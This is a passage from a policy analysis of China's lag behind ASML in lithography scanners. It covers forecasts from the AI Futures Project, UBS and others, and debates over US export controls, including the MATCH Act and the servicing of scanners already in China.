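| SMEE's SSA600, as of 2025 | ASML machines of the early 2000s | 20 years or slightly more |
| Dry ArF scanner with 65 nm resolution, announced in 2024 | Nikon scanner of 2004 | 20 years |
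| Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, in test in 2025 | ASML machines of 2007 to 2010 | 15 to 18 years |
| EUV prototype, completed in 2025 | ASML demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 | 17 to 19 years |

Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that Chinese lithography was at least 20 years behind. Tom's Hardware links this estimate to the SSA600, which would justify it, but Goldman's starting point was different. Zafar's *Goldman Sachs* reports that the bank put Chinese lithography at 65 nm and noted that ASML had needed 20 years and $40 billion to get from there to below 3 nm. Goldman may have been thinking of a dry scanner that China's industry ministry announced in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company develops 65nm capable lithography machine for domestic chipmaking* gives its resolution as below 65 nm, and Asia Times compares it to a Nikon machine from 2004. If so, Goldman may have confused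 the scanner's 65 nm resolution, which is a length, with a node label like "below 3 nm".

Estimates of how far the Chinese prototype scanner at SMIC trails ASML vary by a few years, even when they compare it to nearly the same ASML machine. Some press reports compare it to the NXT:1950i, which ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm-class chips, and so put the lag at 17 years. The AI Futures Project dates the first shipment of the 1950i to 2009 but thinks the prototype is closer to ASML's machines of 2007, which gives a lag of 18 years. Tom's Hardware considers ASML's 28 nm-class machines mature only around 2010, which gives 15 years.

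Matching by resolution also probably makes the Chinese machines look more advanced than they are. The ASML models were commercial products that fabs used around the clock, while Yuliangsheng's was a prototype in trials.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate extended product matching into a forecast. They chose two milestones: large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7 nm production, and of Chinese EUV scanners capable of 5 nm production or better. They used two methods to make an estimate for each milestone.

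The industry method measures how long the world industry took to get from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, then adds that time to the date China started. For immersion DUV, the endpoint is TSMC's start of 7 nm production in 2018, 30 years after Nikon's first DUV research tool and 27 years after ASML's first KrF scanner. The method adds the 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 and the 27 years to SMEE's first KrF scanner in 2011. For EUV, it counts 23 years from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. It dates China's start to either 2015, the year of the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan, or 2021, when Huawei took on a central role.

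The product method starts from the vintage gap. If Yuliangsheng's 2025 scanner resembles ASML's 2007 scanner, it is at a stage ASML reached eight years before it shipped the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and 11 years before TSMC was using immersion scanners to make such chips commercially. If the Chinese EUV prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, it is at a stage ASML reached 14 or 12 years before commercial 5 nm production.

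| Milestone | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Product | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Product | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The paper's median estimates are the midpoints, about 2035 for immersion DUV and about 2040 for EUV. It presents these as base rates to adjust, and says that forecasting either milestone for the 2020s needs a strong justification.

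### How well ASML's history fits China

The ranges in the table understate the uncertainty because they reflect doubt about which dates to count from, but not about China's pace. Both methods assume that Chinese firms cover one year of ASML's past progress in each calendar year (r = 1 in the formula for time to parity), so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. If r were 2, the product method would give 2029 to 2031 for immersion DUV and 2031 to 2032 for EUV. If r were 0.75, it would give 2036 to 2040 for immersion DUV.

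China's record so far is consistent with r of about 1. ASML shipped its first KrF scanner in 1991 and its first immersion scanner in 2004, 13 years later. SMEE sold its first KrF scanner in 2011, and SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in 2025, 14 years later. But this is only one interval, and most of it came before the Chinese government and Huawei began their current lithography effort.

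ASML is also only one example, and an unusual one, because it was inventing the technology. It tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin, which Chinese engineers can use from the start. They can also take ASML's older machines apart, buy parts through intermediaries and hire its former staff. People in the Chinese EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML engineers. The AI Futures Project adds that China may steal more of ASML's secrets, that AI may speed up software and simulation work, and that alternative light sources might succeed, such as Tsinghua University's, which uses a particle accelerator.

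ASML spent some of those years waiting for customers. No fab made 7 nm chips commercially before 2018, so ASML couldn't have reached that milestone sooner even with better scanners. The NXT:1980Di had been on sale for three years when TSMC began 7 nm production. Chinese scanner makers already have a potential customer in SMIC, which has a 7 nm process and can't buy ASML's best immersion scanners. Money is also less of a constraint for them. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they invested in EUV, while China's main state chip fund aims to deploy $48 billion in its third phase and explicitly targets lithography.

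The strongest reasons to expect later dates concern the suppliers and chipmakers that a scanner maker depends on. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers were already world leaders when ASML began working on EUV, whereas many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university projects. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for KrF and ArF scanners. Chinese chipmakers have less experience than TSMC, Samsung and Intel had, and may find it harder to tell whether a flaw on a wafer comes from the scanner or from another step. Export controls on other tools could leave them without suitable production lines for testing an EUV scanner. A fab that can still get an ASML machine will have better yields and higher output with it than with a Chinese one.

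On balance, the date the base rate gives for immersion DUV looks somewhat late. The technology is over 20 years old, China has many ASML machines to study, and Chinese makers don't face the wait for demand that slowed ASML. The case for an earlier EUV date is weaker, because the lack of suppliers matters more for EUV and the prototype depends on ASML parts.

### UBS and ASML's chief executive

In September 2026 analysts at the bank UBS gave what looks like a much earlier date for DUV, expecting China to reach high-volume production of immersion systems within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. They thought it unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They placed China roughly where ASML stood in 2004, a comparison based on patents for light sources and lasers, according to The Next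 Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Patents show what firms are researching rather than what they can manufacture, and these patents don't cover the lens.

UBS and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their dates suggest, because UBS's forecast, as reported, doesn't require 7 nm production. ASML released its first immersion scanner in 2004 and the NXT:1950i five years later. At that pace, a country at the 2004 level in 2026 would have a machine comparable to the NXT:1950i in 2031, the late end of UBS's range, but would not make 7 nm chips at scale until 2040. UBS also noted that ASML reached mass production of EUV machines about 15 years after 2004. The same interval from 2026 ends in about 2041, which is within the AI Futures Project's range.

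A figure of "10 to 15 years" from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, often appears beside these estimates, but he was describing the lag in Chinese chipmaking, not how far SMEE or Yuliangsheng trails ASML. In December 2024 he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that, because of the ban on EUV exports, "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West". Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reads this as a comparison of SMIC and Huawei with Intel, TSMC and Samsung. The AI Futures Project lists the remark among lithography forecasts without distinguishing chipmaking from lithography equipment.

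It also cites Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. ASML's EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so the EUV part of the prediction could come true more than a decade before China makes chips with EUV at scale.

### Did the July 2026 reports refute the forecast?

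The July reports of Chinese immersion scanners do not contradict the AI Futures Project's forecast. The forecast's milestone is 7 nm production at large commercial scale, while the reports describe a handful of 28 nm-class machines on their way to fabs for validation. Some of the press did see a contradiction, including ChinaTechNews, whose *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) set the news against the forecast, then about a month old. This reading is partly due to the forecast's introduction, which gives the mid-2030s for "immersion deep ultraviolet" without mentioning 7 nm.

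The gap between ASML's NXT:1950i and NXT:1980Di is large, even though they have about the same resolution and a 28 nm-class immersion scanner can in principle print 7 nm chips. The NXT:1980Di is better mainly in overlay and speed, which determine whether a fab can expose a layer several times and still get enough working chips at a reasonable cost. Validation is supposed to test whether a machine makes this possible. JPMorgan's analysts made a similar point about the July news, saying that what matters in high-volume manufacturing is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

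The forecast also took into account Yuliangsheng's aim of mass production in 2027 and predicted that its machine would resemble the 1950i. Deliveries in 2026 are at most slightly ahead of that schedule. They still justify moving the estimate a little earlier, because the forecast treats the adoption of domestic scanners by Chinese fabs as one of the most informative signs of progress. The forecast would be refuted only if SMIC or another Chinese fab made 7 nm chips in large commercial volumes with Chinese scanners well before 2032.

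## How the estimates are used in arguments over export controls

An export control on a machine works only as long as the buyer has no adequate substitute. A control on ASML's immersion scanners limits which chips Chinese fabs can produce if no Chinese firm makes a good one. If the fabs can buy a comparable scanner at home, the control mainly deprives ASML of sales. The argument for controlling a tool is therefore stronger when Chinese makers of that tool are further behind.

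### The 2015 decision on etching tools

American officials used evidence of Chinese capability to justify easing export controls on plasma dry etchers in 2015. The year before, SEMI had told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, that China could already make etchers comparable to the ones American firms needed a licence to export. BIS staff visited a Chinese maker of such etchers and a fab that used one. The under secretary in charge of BIS determined that China could get enough etchers of comparable quality from a non-American source, so keeping the control "would be ineffective in achieving its purpose" (Federal Register, 2015). In May, BIS issued a rule making the etchers eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers (Federal Register, 2015). Khan dates their removal from the control list to 2016.

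For this test, BIS looked for Chinese etchers that met the fixed technical parameters in the control, and didn't measure a lag in years. An etcher could meet those parameters and still be years behind Lam Research's newest model. BIS also seems to have read "sufficient quantity" generously, since the notice contains no production figures and four years later Chinese firms still had under 3 percent of the world market for dry etchers.

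### CSET's recommendations and the controls that followed

In 2021 CSET treated the lag as something that policy could prolong. Its recommendations were meant to cut China off from one or more of the five "accelerants":

- **Components.** The United States and its allies should control the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics that go into EUV scanners, and the light sources for immersion scanners. China was already trying to make these parts itself.
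- **Technical data.** They should restrict exports of technical data more tightly. But the United States should make less use of "deemed export" rules, which treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so that foreign engineers would stay.
- **Advanced tools.** They should control advanced machines, especially any that China had yet to acquire, because Chinese engineers can't take apart a machine they don't have.

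Controls on tools and controls on components affect Chinese toolmakers differently. If SMIC can't import an etcher, it may buy one from Naura instead, but Naura will have a harder time supplying it if it can't import the power supply its etcher needs. Much of the dispute over whether controls help or hurt Chinese toolmakers depends on which kind of control people have in mind.

Until 2022, the United States had a "sliding scale" policy that let China buy better equipment over time, but only equipment several years behind the frontier. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces how this changed. In July 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to ship an EUV scanner to SMIC. In December 2020 the Commerce Department barred SMIC from buying American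 items needed only for chips at 10 nm and below. The October 2022 controls went much further, restricting some advanced tools for China as a whole and stopping sales of important components and expert services to Chinese toolmakers.

Japan and the Netherlands followed with narrower rules. Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 categories of equipment, including lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. The Netherlands bans EUV exports to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion scanners. In October 2023, BIS added more types of tool to the American list through *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, published in the Federal Register. The last substantive American update came in December 2024, and Congress has taken the lead since then, according to ChinaTalk's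 *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

### The case for tighter controls

The argument for tighter controls starts with lithography. China can't yet make immersion scanners at scale, but it can still import some, and a fab can use multipatterning to make 7 nm chips with a scanner bought for a 28 nm line. Supporters therefore want to stop sales to the whole country, not just to fabs known to make advanced chips. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls its target "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

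Supporters of tighter controls also want to stop the servicing of machines that China already has. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service it. Supporters consider this a gap in the controls and unfair to American firms, which lose service revenue that their competitors can still earn.

Allen of CSIS thinks no change in American policy would persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools, so partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits. He compares selling China these tools to selling it nuclear submarines. The sales would bring in revenue and might seem to reduce China's need to build its own submarines, but China would copy the ones it bought and keep building its own.

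The comparison fits the Chinese government better than it fits Chinese fabs. The government wanted domestic tools long before the controls, but fabs wanted tools that worked. The former Naura employee who spoke to Reuters said fabs gave Chinese suppliers little chance before 2023. Even if controls can't change the government's goal, they could change which tools fabs buy.

### The MATCH Act

The main proposal for tighter controls is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in the House on 2 April 2026. It would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines, on the grounds that these contain American technology or parts.

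The industry objected strongly, and Baumgartner offered a narrower version later that month, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Freifeld of Reuters reported that the new version dropped many of the new restrictions but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners.

| Provision | As introduced | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Tools barred from all of China | Tools that no "country of concern" makes in high volume at the market leader's level; also all immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etchers, among others | Immersion DUV scanners, and "key chokepoint" tools that officials identify in a review |
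| Facilities cut off | Advanced fabs, and all facilities of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and Chinese toolmakers | Facilities that officials identify as making advanced chips |
| Servicing at those facilities | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with no policy of denial |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |

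The original bill turned the 2015 test into a reason for imposing controls and made it harder for a Chinese tool to qualify as a substitute. In 2015, a Chinese etcher had to meet a fixed threshold and exist in sufficient quantity. Under the bill, a foreign tool would be subject to control unless a Chinese tool matched the product of "the global market leader" and was in high-volume production, a standard few Chinese tools would meet. The bill also covered every immersion scanner by name, so new evidence about Chinese scanners would not have changed whether immersion scanners were controlled. The substitute version of the bill leaves officials to work out how to judge whether China makes a comparable tool.

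As of early December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law, but it is close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it, and that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report of the same endorsement. The version Faisal describes gives allies 150 days and requires American permission for servicing rather than banning it.

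The Dutch government is trying to get the act removed from the defence bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) reports that the bank's worst case includes the loss of up to half of ASML's revenue from servicing existing immersion scanners.

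### The argument that controls shorten the lag

Opponents of tighter controls argue that a ban gives Chinese toolmakers the customers and money they lack. In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters). Opponents also argue that American and allied firms spend their Chinese revenue on research, so losing it would slow them and let Chinese firms catch up sooner.

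ASML has an interest here, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. But the mechanism is plausible, because a fab that can't import a foreign machine has more reason to try a Chinese one. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019 and formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it acted because it feared future ones after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018.

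The claim about research money is harder to assess. In July 2024 Dassen told investors that ASML's sales depend on world demand for wafers and that it doesn't matter which country makes the wafers. If that is right, ASML would eventually find buyers elsewhere for many of the machines it couldn't sell in China. It could not do the same with servicing, because the machines that need servicing are in China.

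### What happened before and after the controls

CSIS's best evidence against the opponents is that China set out to replace foreign equipment before the modern controls began. A technical roadmap for "Made in China 2025", from September 2015, set these targets:

| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 50 percent localization of equipment for 90–32 nm processes | 2020 |
| 50 percent localization of 90 nm lithography machines | 2020 |
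| 30 percent localization of equipment for 20–14 nm processes | 2025 |
| Domestic immersion DUV scanners | 2025 |
| Domestic EUV equipment | 2030 |

The government also funded these goals before the October 2022 controls. The state chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. China has nonetheless done badly on the lithography targets. SMEE sold hardly any 90 nm scanners, and the first reported deliveries of a Chinese immersion scanner came in July 2026.

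Allen also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast from 2015, before most of the controls, and kept growing fast afterwards, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the early controls raised Chinese demand for domestic tools without making foreign parts and expertise harder to get. The controls of 2022 and 2023 did make them harder to get, but in his account interest in domestic tools was already near its maximum by then. Alternatively, he says, growth may have slowed because Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign tools and temporarily bought fewer domestic ones. He says the data can't establish which explanation is correct.

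The figures show that export controls did not create the Chinese equipment industry, but not how fast it would have grown without them, because state subsidies and a boom in Chinese fab construction came at the same time. YMTC's campaign also shows that some firms reacted to controls before they applied, so the years before a control were not free of its effects. The slowdown may mean little, since percentage growth tends to fall as companies get bigger.

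Research spending is also a poor measure of the lag, because a firm may spend more when it is stuck. Allen's figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish such data. The omission matters most in lithography, where Huawei-linked projects now seem to be the most advanced in China.

Allen's other main finding is that technical complexity predicts Chinese progress better than export controls do. China made its greatest progress in sectors without controls, and it came to dominate solar cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted. This is good evidence that an industry can catch up without a ban. It is weaker evidence that bans don't speed up progress, because governments choose what to control partly by looking at what China can't make. The United States relaxed its control on dry etchers because Chinese firms had succeeded with them,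 so by 2016 etching had become an example of progress without controls. EUV is both tightly controlled and extremely difficult, so comparing it with etching can't separate the effect of controls from the effect of difficulty. Allen's comparison also covers broad sectors such as chip design, manufacturing, equipment and materials, not individual types of tool.

The effect of export controls probably differs by tool. Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools had usable machines but needed fabs to try them, so the fabs' fear of being cut off from foreign tools probably helped them a good deal. This seems to have happened even though export bans don't cover most dry etchers. In lithography, the main obstacles are lenses, light sources and precise alignment, which a willing customer can't supply. Chinese fabs already want a domestic immersion scanner. A wider ban would make them want it more,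 but it seems unlikely to make one available many years sooner.

### Servicing the machines already in China

The MATCH Act's servicing clause is contentious because a ban on servicing might stop the scanners already in China, while a ban on new scanners would leave them running. The bill as introduced defines servicing broadly enough to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

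ChinaTalk gives arguments on both sides of whether Chinese fabs could keep their foreign tools running without the makers' support. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the fabs to maintain, calibrate and repair their tools, and some experts think the tools would be unusable within a year without them. But most of these engineers are Chinese and hired locally, so the fabs could hire them if ASML withdrew.

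Parts would be harder to replace than people. An immersion scanner's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. It isn't clear whether the law would stop them from delivering. The Chinese firm RSLaser might be able to supply a replacement, and unauthorised vendors sell copies of many parts. ChinaTalk doesn't expect Chinese fabs to halt, but thinks that losing the use of ASML's machines might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. The risk is smaller in etching and deposition, where China could turn to its own tools, though these may be slower and it couldn't make enough of them right away.

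The lithography lag is a poor guide to this dispute, because keeping a scanner running is much easier than building one. Replacing a scanner's laser, for example, doesn't require a Chinese firm that can match Zeiss's lenses. China could be 15 years behind ASML in making immersion scanners and still keep many of ASML's machines in use, perhaps with more downtime and worse alignment.

The licence requirement in the December version adds to the uncertainty because its effect would depend on how many licences officials granted. ChinaTalk expects the Trump administration to enforce the act no more than it has to.

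### Why chip output can grow while the lag remains

Chinese fabs can increase their output of advanced chips even if Chinese scanner makers make no progress. Their output depends on how many scanners they have, how many wafers each scanner exposes, how many exposures each wafer needs and what share of the chips work (the yield). If a fab raised its yield from 40 to 60 percent, it would get 50 percent more working chips from the same scanners.

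China has also bought more equipment than it could immediately use. In mid-2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, which CSIS takes to mean that many tools were still waiting to be installed. Fabs can raise output by installing these tools or by moving scanners from older production lines to advanced ones. Output can therefore rise even while Chinese-made scanners lag far behind, so rising output is weak evidence that China has caught up in lithography. The lag limits output once fabs need more scanners than they can import or keep running.

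### Which measure each side uses

Supporters of tighter controls usually cite the vintage gap in lithography, while opponents prefer figures that show how quickly Chinese firms are growing. Both sides can also choose among market-share figures. CSIS puts Chinese firms' share of the world equipment market at 3.2 percent in 2023 and their share of the Chinese market at 9.6 percent, though it notes that Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 percent. Estimates of China's localization rate for 2025 range from 21 to 35 percent. People arguing that China still depends on foreign tools can cite the lowest figure, while those arguing that controls have backfired can cite the highest.

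The same fact can also support opposite policies. In 2014 SEMI used Chinese success in etching to argue for lifting a control. In 2026 the sponsors of the MATCH Act listed AMEC and Naura among the companies that should lose access to American technology, partly because Chinese toolmakers help China get around controls. These positions are compatible because a good Chinese etcher makes a ban on sales of American etchers less useful, but makes a ban on foreign parts more useful if it depends on them.

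The relevant question for the MATCH Act is whether Chinese fabs can get enough adequate immersion scanners at home before the ban expires. Both House versions would expire after five years, so if Congress passes a similar version this winter, it will lapse around the end of 2031. UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion systems between 2028 and 2031, which would weaken the ban for 28 nm chips while it was still in force. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese scanners only around 2035, in which case the ban would still restrict advanced chips when it expired.
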